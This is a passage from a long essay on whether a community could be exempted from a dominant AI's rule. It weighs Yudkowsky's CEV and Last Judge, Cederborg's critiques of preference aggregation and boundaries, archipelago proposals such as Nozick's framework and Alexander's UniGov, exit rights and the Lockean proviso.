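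It is odd to call leaving people alone an imposition, because exempting the valley takes from outsiders only the power to decide how its people live, and they may never have had a right to that power. But the man who tortures minds on his own computer could also say he wants power only over his own affairs. Rovner's principle needs a list of exceptions to deal with him, and Yudkowsky doubted that any programmer was wise enough to write one. He expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that CEV would replace itself with a system that had a bill of rights, and that people would then say the designers should never have put those rights to a vote.

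### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky offered Rovner a safeguard called a Last Judge. The programmers would pick someone tolerant and broad-minded, show that person the future the AI had worked out, and ask for a yes or no. If the judge said no, the AI would shut down without acting. The judge could not ask for changes.

A one-bit verdict is too little to exempt anyone, because the judge can only accept or reject a future as a whole. Suppose she sees a future in which eight billion people flourish and the AI has flooded the valley to make a reservoir. The valley's 10,000 residents would have to hope that she would reject an excellent future for their sake, at a time when someone else might be about to build an AI that would kill everybody. To decide separately whether each of 1,000 communities should be exempt, she would need 1,000 bits, and she would then be steering the future rather than just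 accepting or rejecting it.

The judge would also have to tell the wrong from the merely strange. Yudkowsky was certain that something about a good future would horrify people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800, including most abolitionists. If the judge stopped the AI at the first shock, she would stop every good future along with the bad ones. He therefore wanted someone hard to shock, but such a person might not be much troubled by the end of one valley's way of life.

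If the judge said no, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try another definition of what humanity wants. He would allow only about three tries in all, because a team that tried sixteen definitions could pick whichever result it liked. After making the last decision, the programmers would start the AI irrevocably and have no further special role. He also insisted that he could always decline to take part in the project, and called this his "unalienable right". The people of the valley could also decline to help build CEV, but it would still apply to them.

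### How a few fanatics could control the outcome

Even if humanity deserves Yudkowsky's trust, the AI still needs a method for combining wishes that conflict. Arbital's page on CEV adopted one that Nick Bostrom had suggested in 2009 to help a person torn between several moral theories. In the version for CEV, each person has a simulated delegate in a parliament, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the AI will do. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) showed that a small group of fanatics could control this parliament even if every delegate represented its person perfectly.

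The flaw comes from a feature that protects minorities. The delegates must bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, so that an option with 1% of the votes would have a 1% chance of winning, although no lottery ever takes place. Without this pretence, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. With it, events could go as follows:

1. Suppose 1% of people regard everyone else as heretics and sincerely want the AI to hurt heretics as much as it can. They would still trade a small chance of this maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.
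2. Unless they get a better offer, their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment, and every delegate must treat this as a 1% chance that it will happen.
3. The heretics' delegates can remove that chance only by agreeing to something the fanatics prefer to it.
4. Most heretics would rather suffer the lesser punishment for certain than run a 1% risk of the maximum.
5. So both sides vote for the lesser punishment, and the AI inflicts it.

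The lesser punishment can be appalling, provided the AI can think of something far worse. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and supplied some rough numbers. Let a heretic value a wonderful future at 1, getting nothing at 0, and hell at −100. With fanatics at 1% of the population, the lottery is worth this much to the heretic:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

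Getting nothing is slightly better than that, so the heretics would let the fanatics have the entire future. If the AI could devise a hell worth −10,000, the lottery would be worth −99.01, and the heretics would accept a guaranteed outcome nearly as bad as the original hell. The parliament therefore gives the most power to whoever wants to do the most damage, since someone who wanted to inflict only mild harm could extract only a small concession.

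The same procedure may work tolerably well for one undecided person, because moral theories rarely require that other moral theories suffer. Among billions of people, some will certainly want to hurt others. In his note, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could miss this flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He added that CEV was probably a bad thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt, however long they deliberated. This is much more cautious than his 2004 position, but it is a reason to delay building such an AI, not a concession that designers should guarantee anyone an exemption.

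A different voting method might only change who is in control. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg considers an AI that always chooses any option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. A bloc of 51% that agreed about everything, and mildly preferred to hurt the other 49%, would get its way. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would drop the idea for fear of civil war, but a majority with a dominant AI to carry it out would run no risk.

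He also considers adding up everyone's preferences after adjusting each person's scores to have the same variance, a standard measure of how spread out they are. This sounds fair, but it gives enormous power to a man he calls Bob, who wants exactly one outcome and thinks all the others equally worthless. If there are N options and Bob gives his favourite a score of 1 and the rest 0, the variance of his scores is

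(1/N) × (1 − 1/N), or roughly 1/N

Dividing by the square root of the variance makes the variance equal to 1 and leaves Bob's favourite about √N points above everything else. For someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, the same adjustment leaves a gap of only 2 points between the two halves. Bob can therefore outvote eight billion such people once √N is more than 16 billion, which takes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. There are far more options than that here, because they include every successor AI that anyone could design.

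So a sect, a bare majority or one obsessive person might decide what happens to the valley, depending on which formula the designers picked.

### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg traces the trouble to the way the AI acquires preferences about particular people. A heretic has no more influence over what the AI wants for her than over what it wants for anyone else. His modified rule lets the AI take a preference about a person into account only if at least one of two conditions holds:

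- The preference counts as concern for that person's well-being.
- That person would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same rule applies to everyone. The fanatics' wish to hurt heretics fails both tests, so the AI ignores it. The fanatics' delegates can no longer threaten anyone with the maximum punishment, so the heretics' delegates have no reason to accept the lesser one.

Cederborg later generalized the requirement to say that each person should have meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. He argues that no AI can meet this requirement and also do what a group wants. His example in the 2025 essay is Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain the sort of person who likes doing so. Everyone else wants the AI to alter him to stop liking it. They all feel equally strongly, nobody thinks the alteration would violate his rights, it would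 have no side effects, and everyone including Dave agrees that the group wants it done. An AI that does what the group wants must alter Dave, which it couldn't do if it gave him meaningful influence over preferences that refer to him. Since CEV is meant to do what humanity wants, Cederborg concludes that it can't guarantee each person this influence and still be CEV.

Yudkowsky would presumably answer as he answered Rovner, that the guarantee makes humanity's choice for it. Cederborg replies that humanity has no will for the guarantee to override. Billions of people disagree, even about how to settle disagreements, so they have a collective will only after somebody has chosen a formula for combining their wishes, and different formulas produce very different wills. Yudkowsky conceded part of this in 2004, when he wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."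 Cederborg compares a person in a group to a cell in a person. If Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave no living cells behind, doing what he wants will kill every cell in his body. Cederborg thinks it should be no more surprising if doing what a group wants is terrible for its members.

Cederborg's reply is weaker where nearly everyone agrees. Almost any sensible formula would have the AI prevent the paperclips in Arbital's example, and it seems fair to call that humanity's will. But people would probably disagree about the valley even after long reflection, and then the choice of formula could determine what happens to it. If the designers left the exemption to the AI's verdict, they would still influence the answer, but they would be less likely to know in which direction.

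The modified rule might still not protect the people in the valley from interference. Many outsiders would want the valley's children vaccinated out of concern for their well-being, and the rule lets the AI consider that concern whether or not anyone in the valley approves. Even Dave's critics might have been worried about his joints. The rule excludes malice but not benevolence, which is the more likely reason for outsiders to interfere with a peaceful farming community. The more general requirement seems stricter, but Cederborg defines "meaningful influence" loosely and expects many unclear cases. He offers the requirement as a way to reject bad designs and doesn't claim that every design that meets it is safe.

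### Harm that crosses no boundary

The designers could also give the valley a boundary and build the AI never to cross it. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* proposes defining people's safety as the preservation of their membranes, just as a bacterium survives only if its membrane holds and a country stays sovereign only if nobody invades it. For a human mind, this would include being able to resist manipulation. The essay quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who wants to "treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences". One advantage for the valley is that the AI could leave its people alone without knowing what they wanted, or would want on reflection.

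In *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (2024), Cederborg describes a very strict membrane around a man called Steve. The AI may not do anything that affects what Steve does or experiences, and it has no access to information from inside. An AI that wanted to hurt Steve could still create minds that he would care about, hurt them, and make sure he never found out. It wouldn't have to look inside the membrane to know which minds to create, because an enemy who knew Steve before the AI existed could tell it. In the valley's case, a former neighbour might describe a farmer's dead brother, and the AI might torment a thousand minds modelled on the brother in a data centre on the other side of the world.

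Some philosophers would deny that this hurts the farmer, since nothing in her life goes differently. On their view, the membrane has protected her, and only the created minds are victims. But most people would be appalled to learn that such a thing might be happening on their account, and would probably say that it wronged them. Designers could forbid this trick, but Cederborg mainly worries that an AI cleverer than its designers would find others that they could never have thought of. The AI's sincere respect for the membrane would then not protect Steve, because the AI could hurt him without breaking that commitment.

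He concludes that a membrane has to prevent the AI from wanting to hurt Steve at all. The membrane must therefore meet the same requirement as before and extend to the point at which the AI decides which preferences about Steve to adopt.

The extension doesn't cover everything Steve cares about. Suppose he cares enormously about how an AI treats a certain historical monument. The AI may treat the monument in a way that makes him wish nobody had built the AI, even if it has no wish to hurt him. Cederborg accepts this, because other people may care just as deeply about the monument and want something different done with it. If everyone's membrane covered everything they cared about, the membranes would contradict one another, much as the promises about house paint did. Protecting people when the AI adopts its preferences avoids the contradiction, because if Steve objects to one preference and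 his neighbour to another, the AI can drop both.

Cederborg's extended membrane would protect the people of a valley from being targeted by an AI, but it wouldn't exempt them from the effects of the AI's decisions. If a distant city wants electricity, that preference isn't about the people of the valley, so they have no say over it. An AI with the membrane could therefore dam their river without intending to harm anyone.

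### Two people who want each other punished

A guarantee would be easier to justify if everyone had agreed to it. Critch has suggested that a boundary might serve as the fallback in a negotiation about AI, meaning what each party gets if the talks fail. On this view, billions of people could count as having accepted the fallback without ever communicating, because each could work out that the others would accept it too. Cederborg thinks two people, call them Anna and Boris, are enough to defeat this argument. Each regards the other as a heretic, thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics as much as possible, and would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty.

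| The AI punishes | Anna's response | Boris's response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Rejects it, since Boris goes free | Rejects it, since Anna goes free |
| Anna only | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Boris only | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| Both | Rejects it | Rejects it |

None of the four outcomes is acceptable to both Anna and Boris. Having them choose without knowing who they will turn out to be wouldn't help unless it also took away their moral convictions, and then they would hardly be the same people.

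Critch's stated aim suggests the reply that if boundaries are more fundamental than preferences, Anna's wish to have Boris punished gives her no veto over his boundary, and the fallback can stand without her consent. This reply keeps the boundary as a rule but gives up the claim that everyone would have agreed to it. Cederborg is willing to give up that claim, because he argues that a safe design must be one that a committed punisher would reject on moral grounds, since anything that satisfied such a person would be dreadful for nearly everyone else.

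The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, wants to measure proposals against a baseline. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), he discusses plans for using powerful AI to get the world past the danger of an AI catastrophe. He thinks that people have a duty to make such plans "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". A Pareto improvement leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. To choose a plan, he would look for what economists call the Nash bargaining solution. In its standard form, this is the plan x that gives the largest value of

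(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)

where uᵢ(x) is how much person i values the plan and dᵢ is what that person would get if there were no agreement. A plan that leaves anyone with almost no gain makes the whole product small, so the formula favours plans that spread the gains around. For dᵢ, davidad proposes what each person could expect if a lottery made somebody dictator.

In a 2024 reply to him, Cederborg pointed out that the parliament starts from the same lottery. The small chance of a fanatical dictator makes everyone's dᵢ so low that even a horrible plan can count as a gain. A world without the AI would be a safer baseline, because a lesser punishment would then no longer count as an improvement. But Anna and Boris each think that a world run by an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is worse than a world with no AI. Every row of the table leaves at least one of them below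 that baseline, so a rule that permits only Pareto improvements would reject every plan.

Anna and Boris have this effect only if no amount of wealth would compensate them. Suppose there are ten heretics, and Boris dislikes each unit of wealth any of them gains as much as he enjoys gaining one himself. If the AI gives each heretic 1 unit and Boris 20, he comes out 10 ahead and everyone gains. Most people who disapprove of their neighbours would probably accept such compensation, since they already trade with them. But Cederborg's argument requires only two people who would not, and it is easy to believe that they exist among eight billion.

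Because davidad asks for plans "as close as possible" to Pareto improvements, he can still recommend one when no perfect plan exists. He then needs a measure of closeness that gives Anna's disappointment that Boris goes unpunished much less weight than the pain Boris would feel if he were punished. His text may supply one, because he also wants plans to do well "from a depersonalized well-being perspective" and to respect what he calls the natural boundaries of humans. He also asks less of AI than Yudkowsky did. His system would stay locked in a secure computer and produce only plans for limited tasks over limited periods, such as supplying clean water. People could change course when each period ended, so a mistake about the valley might last only until the next plan.

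### What each choice risks for the valley

If the designers leave the matter to the AI's verdict, the valley's people risk losing everything to a decision in which they have 1/800,000 of the say. Humanity might conclude on reflection that nobody should grow up without modern medicine, or that the valley should become a reservoir. The Last Judge might see this and allow it. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely this is, since it depends on what billions of people would think after a kind of reflection that nobody has gone through.

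A guarantee would protect the valley only as well as its wording allowed. If the wording permitted concern for well-being, outsiders could use it to override the valley for its own good, but if it excluded such concern, the AI might have no reason to tell the villagers that the slope above them was about to collapse. If the designers promised too much, their promises would conflict, and a promise covering only the AI's preferences about people would leave the river unprotected. Yudkowsky expected to get at least three in ten rights wrong. If that estimate is fair and the valley's exemption is no easier to draft than the other rights, the designers would have at best a 70% chance of getting it right.

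The valley might still reasonably prefer those odds to an unknown chance under CEV, especially if the designers let its people give up or relax the guarantee later. The choice would then be easier to reverse, at least for the adults. That option would not help the fifteen-year-old who wants to leave when her parents won't let her, and she might need a rule that the AI enforces against the valley.

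## The case for self-governing enclaves under a few common rules

The central rule in archipelago proposals is that no community may stop anyone from leaving. Each community otherwise lives more or less as it likes inside its own border, and a common authority enforces the exit rule along with a few others. On this view, the valley needs a border and control over what happens inside it, but not complete freedom from the AI.

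The valley's people mostly object to living by other people's choices about work, worship, schooling and medicine, and self-rule would let them make those choices themselves. Decisions made elsewhere would still affect them, but Denmark has never controlled its neighbours' wars or the price of oil, and most people would call it self-governing. It seems unreasonable to require more independence than Denmark has before counting 10,000 farmers as exempt.

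Self-rule also does more for a small minority than a vote does. Muldoon points out in *Local Diversity and Polycentric Democracy* that a group with 30% of the votes may not get its way 30% of the time. It may never get its way if no larger coalition needs its votes. Under self-rule, the valley's people would give up what little say they have over everything in exchange for nearly all the say over the few things they care about most.

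### Nozick's framework for utopia

The best-known philosophical version of this case is in the last part of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick asks the reader to imagine being able to create any world by thinking of it, with any inhabitants, on the condition that all its rational inhabitants have the same power. Anyone who can think of a better world may leave for it. If you create a world where everyone exists to serve you, everyone else will leave. The worlds that last are those whose members can't imagine another lasting world they would prefer.

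Nozick compares the result to a competitive market. Suppose a doctor would bring benefits worth 100 to one community and 80 to another. If the first gave her only 60, the second could offer 79 and still gain. The first therefore has to offer her about 80 or lose her, even if its leaders are selfish.

People can't create worlds by thinking, so the nearest real equivalent is a framework in which they can found, join and leave communities. The framework doesn't enforce any way of life, so a community within it can be communist or strictly religious, provided its members joined freely. Nozick supports this framework mainly because he thinks people differ too much for one society to be best for all of them, and nobody can work out in advance which society would suit whom. Econlib's *Subversive Innovation*, an essay on the framework, describes the search for a good community as a process of discovery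 that goes faster when communities compete for members.

That competition would probably be weaker under a dominant AI. If the AI treats patients better than any doctor can, communities that accept its help have little reason to compete for her. The valley has refused that help and still needs her badly, so she would have some bargaining power there but very little anywhere else. The same would be true of the valley's shepherds and teachers.

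### Kukathas and the limits of toleration

Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, gave the idea its name in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He describes a liberal society as a collection of separate authorities that tolerate one another without sharing a conception of justice. None of them has to be liberal internally. A community has authority over its members because they go along with it, so their most important freedom is to stop doing so and leave.

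Kukathas would let the wider state do very little about what happens inside a community. He thinks that an authority strong enough to correct every bad community would be more dangerous than the communities it corrected. He accepts that some communities would leave children unschooled or deny them blood transfusions. Under his rules the valley would keep almost everything it asked for. If the parents of the girl with meningitis refused the AI's antibiotics, nobody outside the valley would overrule them.

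His worry about concentrated power loses some of its force here. People in a world of ordinary states can decline to create the dangerous authority, but a dominant AI already has the power, so the remaining question is how far it should use it. The blog Survey & Range traces the archipelago idea from Nozick through Kukathas to later writers, and says that consent greatly complicates the idea because citizens must be able to leave. The version that deals with this problem most fully is a piece of blog fiction.

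### What UniGov would do

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander (2014) imagines a wizard who reveals a chain of uninhabited islands. The wizard gives a free ship to any group of like-minded people big enough to support itself. Each group writes a charter and picks its own form of government, such as direct democracy or absolute monarchy.

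Alexander is trying to solve a problem in liberalism. A strict harm principle lets government act only against violence and theft, so it leaves out real but indirect harms, such as cigarette advertisements that lead more people to smoke. A looser principle covers those harms, but almost anything can be described as an indirect harm to society, so people go back to trying to ban one another's ways of life. In the archipelago, each community chooses its own principle. The valley could ban advertising and smartphones without persuading eight billion people that they are harmful.

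The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, with six tasks.

| Task | What the valley keeps | What the valley loses |
|---|---|---|
| Banning war | Its land, without needing an army | The option of fighting, and a contribution to the common military |
| Policing externalities | A claim against anyone who dams or poisons its river | The last word on its own smoke and livestock diseases once they reach a neighbour |
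| Blocking unwanted media | Control over what outsiders broadcast or send in | Any chance to preach to communities that don't want to hear it |
| Guaranteeing exit | Members who have chosen to stay | The power to hold or threaten those who want to go |
| Teaching children about other communities | The rest of their schooling | Control over what they learn about the outside |
| Taxing | Its own arrangements for sharing income | Some income, with no vote on how UniGov spends it |

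The ban on war restricts the valley least, because its people never planned to fight anyone. They may benefit most from the policing of externalities, the harms that one community's activities impose on another. Alexander's example is carbon emissions, which UniGov would stop by force if it had to. A rule like that would give the valley a right to object to an upstream dam, instead of leaving it only able to plead. But UniGov still has to decide which effects count. A neighbouring town might call the valley's unvaccinated children an externality, and the two communities would then be having the old argument about indirect harm again.

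The media rule lets communities decide which media to allow in, and individual members may not like the result. An island of people who reject modern technology can stop anyone from importing televisions. By the same rule, the valley's council could keep out a newspaper that one of its residents wanted to read.

The exit rule protects individuals. Alexander imagines a conservative Christian community, Christiantopia, where a daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can ask for a ticket at a UniGov embassy and fly the next day, free of charge, to a community that suits her. If anyone uses even slight coercion to keep her, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". The punishment is presumably a joke, but the rule still needs a definition of coercion. A mother might say that she will never speak to her daughter again. If that counts as coercion, UniGov has to police family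 quarrels, and if it doesn't, a community can keep people from leaving through social pressure alone.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), on a survey of unusual legal systems, describes how this can happen. Some Romani communities consider all outsiders unclean because outsiders don't know, and so can't obey, their purity rules. Outsiders' contempt for Romani people makes life elsewhere even harder. A Romani court can therefore enforce its judgments just by threatening to exclude someone from the only society in which life seems tolerable.

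The valley loses the most from the teaching rule. UniGov sets fairly strict laws on how communities raise children, since an abused child may not know that escape is possible. Every child also takes a class from a UniGov representative, who describes the other communities, gives "a basic non-brainwashed view of the world" and tells them where to go if they want to leave. They can move to UniGov's capital, which is neutral and admits everyone, and UniGov offers a ship to anyone who can gather enough support. However fair the class is, it makes the valley's way of life one option among many. If an AI taught the class, it might be better company than anyone else the children know, even if it told them only the truth.

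Taxes pay for all this. Alexander worries that parents will move to a place with excellent, expensive schools and leave once their children have grown up. UniGov would tax such people more in their new homes, and might keep the money itself so that the daughter who fled Christiantopia doesn't have to fund the community she left. In what he calls his fantasy, nobody sees UniGov as an enemy, and people in every community are extremely patriotic about belonging to the archipelago.

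*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a later essay on Alexander's idea, describes UniGov as having one narrow job, making every society respect the right of exit. This understates its powers, since the laws on child-rearing alone would apply in every household in the valley with children. The valley would be exempt from most rules and protected against some effects, but UniGov would keep final authority.

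### An AI in UniGov's place

In *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star*, EverythingWrongWithSSC asks who would control UniGov's military, who would choose its teachers, and what would check either. Alexander doesn't answer these questions in his essay. Commenters replied that he meant the archipelago as a model for judging whether real decisions move toward or away from it, and Alexander himself says that it "doesn't look like a practical solution for real problems". The archipelago is more practical for a dominant AI, which would resemble the wizard fairly closely. The AI could stop any war, it would need no soldiers or taxes from the valley, and nobody could bribe it.

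In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a "benevolent dictator" scenario in which an AI runs society by strict rules that most people think are good for them. The AI divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including one for religious people and one for those who want a traditional life. Some rules apply everywhere, such as those against harming people, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence, and each sector adds its own. People can move between sectors whenever they like, and the AI teaches every child that they can.

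The list is nearly the same as UniGov's, but UniGov would have let the valley enforce its own laws. In Tegmark's sectors the AI carries out all punishments, even for breaking local rules, and a person who breaks one can choose to leave for good. The valley's elders could ban work on the sabbath, but they would have to rely on the AI to enforce the ban, so people who had refused the AI's rule would be living under it more directly than before.

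Tegmark's "libertarian utopia" looks better for them. Its Earth has machine zones, mixed zones, and human-only zones that ban any machine with human-level general intelligence or above. But this world has no dominant AI. It contains many superintelligent minds that compete and cooperate, and property rights keep the peace. Under a dominant AI, a human-only zone would exist only as long as the AI applied the ban to itself. The ban would also interfere with UniGov's other tasks, because the AI would need human staff to teach the valley's children and run an embassy there.

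Communication delays give a dominant AI a reason to delegate decisions to other machines, but little reason to let the valley govern itself. Tegmark calculates that a message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and back. For a small AI performing a billion operations a second, that delay would feel like four months, so having a central AI approve its every decision would be very inefficient. But people think no faster than about a tenth of a second, so the central AI could supervise a farmer from the other side of the world without keeping him waiting.

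Recent proposals have tried to divide up UniGov's power. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, argues that Nozick's framework is arguably the closest thing to a consensus, among people who write about life after advanced AI, on what a good society would look like. Ramsahoye sorts possible futures by how well communities pass on their cultures and how open their borders are:

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
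|---|---|---|
| Strong cultures | Each community locks its members in | Many cultures last, and people move among them |
| Weak cultures | Every culture decays, and none can be revived from outside | One culture takes over everywhere |

Ramsahoye prefers strong cultures with open borders, and proposes a variation on UniGov in which AI agents represent cultures in a virtual parliament. The valley would have an advocate that accurately modelled its values. But the agents would represent perspectives and cultures, so a fifteen-year-old who disagreed with the valley would have to hope that another culture's agent took up her case.

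In the same article, Aaron Aggarwal explains why the preferred combination is hard to reach. A community that closes its borders and filters its information to keep its culture from dissolving also traps its members and keeps them from learning about alternatives. Aggarwal thinks it is an open question whether communities can defend themselves selectively enough to avoid this. The valley's council would face this problem each time it decided whether to let in a book.

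In *Farewell to Westphalia*, Hope and Ludlow (2025) propose replacing central authority with communities that govern themselves using blockchains, which are shared records held on many computers so that no single party can alter them. They object that centralized government invites tyranny and corruption and has a single point of failure. The objections about tyranny and a single point of failure apply very well to an AI in UniGov's place. But their own example of a gold mine suggests a limit to the remedy. Without some form of governance, they write, the mine belongs to whoever can grab it. A blockchain could record that the valley belongs to its people, and no corrupt official could quietly change the entry. If an AI took the land anyway, the record would make the theft obvious but wouldn't prevent it.

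### Children who never agreed

The children of a community's founders don't sign its charter, so within about eighty years everyone there would be living under terms that somebody else had accepted. Defenders can reply that no child anywhere agrees to the laws of her birthplace, and that a child with an embassy nearby and a free ticket out would have more choice than nearly any child alive today.

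The reply is true, but it sets a low standard. The case for letting a community ban films or dissent rests on its members having volunteered. France doesn't justify applying its laws to French children that way, so an archipelago owes its children something that ordinary countries don't.

Nozick saw this problem and didn't resolve it. He thought children must find out what other communities exist, but noticed that parents might think it important that they not know about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. Kukathas leaves the decision with the community, and Alexander gives it to UniGov. They disagree about who should have authority over a six-year-old, but somebody else has it under either arrangement, so she isn't exempt.

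For a case like meningitis, Alexander's answer seems better, since a child who dies of it can't leave at eighteen. It is harder to say how much an AI should tell a healthy child about cities she has never asked about. An archipelago might reasonably give the valley's adults a wide exemption and its children a narrow one. Many parents would object, because they wanted an exemption mainly to raise their children in their own way.

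Ramsahoye mentions that a state with advanced technology could one day design its members' minds so that none of them ever wanted to leave. The exit right would still be in force, but it would serve no purpose because nobody would use it. A rule against this would have to cover how communities shape their members' wishes, which every family also does in a milder way.

### What leaving costs

Alexander doubts that people would use exit rights much even without such interference. He points out that Americans can get a passport cheaply and live next to Canada, a large, rich country where most people speak English and whose policies many Americans say they prefer. Yet very few move there. Property, jobs, friends and family keep people where they are.

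The economist Charles Tiebout proposed in 1956 that people sort themselves among towns according to the taxes and services each one offers. Muldoon compares this model with American census data. About 10% of Americans now move in a given year, down from about 20% in the 1960s, and only about 3.5% leave their county. Of those who say they want to move, about one in five do. Their most common reason is a nicer house, and their least common is dissatisfaction with public services. These moves are between towns with broadly similar ways of life, so the figures can't show how many people would flee a community they hated. But they do suggest that staying put is weak evidence of contentment.

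An AI could make it much easier for a girl to leave her enclave by paying her fare, finding her a home and teaching her the local language. But she would still lose the company of her mother and of everyone who remembers her as a child.

Kukathas thinks a choice can be free even if it means losing a great deal. He has a point about the mother, who wrongs nobody by staying at home. His argument is less convincing about losses that the community itself imposes. Suppose the valley owns its land in common, and a woman who has farmed it for twenty-five years leaves with nothing. Or suppose its girls finish school at twelve and marry at seventeen. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that women in many traditional groups are much less able to leave than men, partly because of poorer schooling and early marriage, and that they have the most reason to want to leave.

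For the right to leave to be useful to these women, the valley must not withhold the property and knowledge they need to leave. UniGov would then need rules about how the valley divides property, how long girls stay in school and when they may marry. Each rule would make leaving easier but reduce the valley's self-rule. Kukathas lets communities keep extensive self-rule and accepts that many people will find it very hard to leave. Alexander's version gives up more self-rule to make leaving easier, and I can't see a version that maximizes both.

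People who leave also affect those who stay. If departures exceeded births and arrivals by 2% of the population a year, the valley would lose half its people in about thirty-five years, and the clinic might lose its only nurse much sooner. Muldoon argues that this kind of sorting tends to favour people who can afford to move. Richer towns can outbid poorer ones for good teachers, which makes it harder for the next generation in the poorer towns to catch up.

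Large societies also attract people because of their size. They have specialized hospitals, more kinds of work and many more possible friends and spouses, and a community of 10,000 can't make its own medical scanners or most of its own medicines. EverythingWrongWithSSC argues that communities would have to be large if each had to support itself, that this would be a very inefficient way to organize work, and that people would put up with oppressive communities to get the goods they needed. Trade between communities would ease these problems, but it would make a small community dependent on whoever sold it medicine.

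If the valley slowly emptied because its young people preferred cities, a defender could say that nobody had wronged anyone. Nozick's framework protects people's freedom to try a way of life but doesn't guarantee that it will last. But a dominant AI largely controls how attractive the cities are. It could offer every eighteen-year-old in the valley a house by the sea, without breaking a rule or coercing anyone, and the valley's community might be gone in two generations.

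### Power over people who can leave

Even if leaving were cheap and easy, how a community treats the people who stay would still matter. Lazar argues that governing power is acceptable only if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. An open border doesn't establish any of these. If the valley's council sold its judgments to the highest bidder, the daily flight to the capital wouldn't make those judgments fair. Nor does the option of leaving make people equals, since a wife who is free to divorce her husband may still have to ask him for money every week.

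Alexander's best reply is that exit helps when nothing else has worked. He compares it to shelters for battered women, which don't end abuse but which hardly anyone would want to close. He also expects exit to improve the communities people might leave, because a factory town that mistreats its workers will lose them to another town. Both are good reasons to guarantee exit, but the second depends on the town needing workers, which an AI could change. Neither shows that exit is enough without a say in how the community is run.

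The valley's people could elect their council and also be free to leave it, but they could do neither with UniGov. EverythingWrongWithSSC calls UniGov's taxes "taxation without representation", and people who move to another island to avoid them will still have to pay UniGov taxes there.

### Leaving a community and leaving the order

When the daughter flies out of Christiantopia, she is still in the archipelago, and UniGov enforces the same common rules where she lands. A group that takes the free ship and settles an empty island is also still under UniGov. Ramsahoye says a true right of exit must include a way for dissatisfied groups to found new societies, but those societies would also belong to the world federation that the article recommends.

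The valley's residents originally asked to leave the order altogether, not to govern themselves within it. In Alexander's story, a group might conceivably go to the "barbaric outside world", but a world with a globally dominant AI has no outside. In 1748 David Hume attacked the idea that people accept a government by continuing to live under it. He compared it to saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, when he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. Moving between enclaves in an archipelago is like changing cabins on that ship. It may make someone's life much better, but it doesn't show that they have accepted the AI's authority.

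People can therefore restrain a cruel council by leaving its enclave, but they can't restrain a cruel AI this way because, as Bostrom noted, emigration is no check on a bad singleton. Contented communities also wouldn't show that people had agreed to the AI's rule, since anyone who hadn't agreed would have had nowhere else to go.

Defenders of the archipelago have a serious reason for not letting communities leave UniGov. If the valley could leave, it could close the embassy, and the fifteen-year-old would lose her way out. A community's right to leave UniGov would let it take away its members' right to leave the community. (Nozick discusses a different case, that of independents who never join the state.) This reason doesn't apply to a single adult who wants to live alone on a mountain under no authority, because nobody could be trapped there with him. UniGov would still hold him to its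 rules on war and externalities, since he could harm others by, for example, starting a forest fire.

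## The case for reserving each person a share of resources

A reserved share is a fixed portion of resources that belongs to a person whatever the AI does with the rest. It would help a man who wants to live alone on a mountain, who needs something to live on but has no use for a charter, an embassy or a council. It would also help a woman who leaves a valley with nothing after farming its common land for twenty-five years. The share would belong to a person and not to a place, so she could take hers with her, and neither of them would have to ask a council how to use it.

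A reserved share might also take very little from other people. On Earth, when one community keeps land, others can't have it, so outsiders have a reason to resent the valley for keeping its fields. But an AI that collected energy from the whole solar system could give every dissenter more than any king has owned, and the people who accepted its rule would barely notice the loss. They could leave the valley alone without approving of its way of life.

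### Enough and as good

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the philosopher John Locke argued that people come to own unowned land by working on it, at least where they leave "enough, and as good" for others. He compared this to drinking from a river, which harms nobody, however much one person drinks, because a whole river of the same water remains. Under this condition, known as the Lockean proviso, an AI could take over the solar system only if it left enough and as good for the valley.

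Nozick noticed that a strict reading of the proviso would forbid all ownership once anything ran short. Suppose Zoe arrives and finds no land left. Yusuf, who took the last plot, did not leave her "enough and as good", so he had no right to it. But then Xavier, who took the plot before that, left Yusuf with nothing he could rightfully take, so Xavier had no right to his plot either. The same reasoning rules out every earlier claim, including the first.

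Nozick therefore proposed a weaker version. Someone who takes a resource may end other people's chance to acquire it, but he must compensate them if ending their free use of it leaves them worse off. For example, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes for a drink. The AI could take every asteroid and owe the valley nothing, because no farmer there has ever used one. But the valley's people have used the river for generations, so the AI would have to compensate them if taking it left them worse off.

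The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compares private ownership only with leaving a thing unowned, even though people might instead have owned it jointly or someone else might have used it better. Left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner ask for much more than Nozick, holding that each person has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources.

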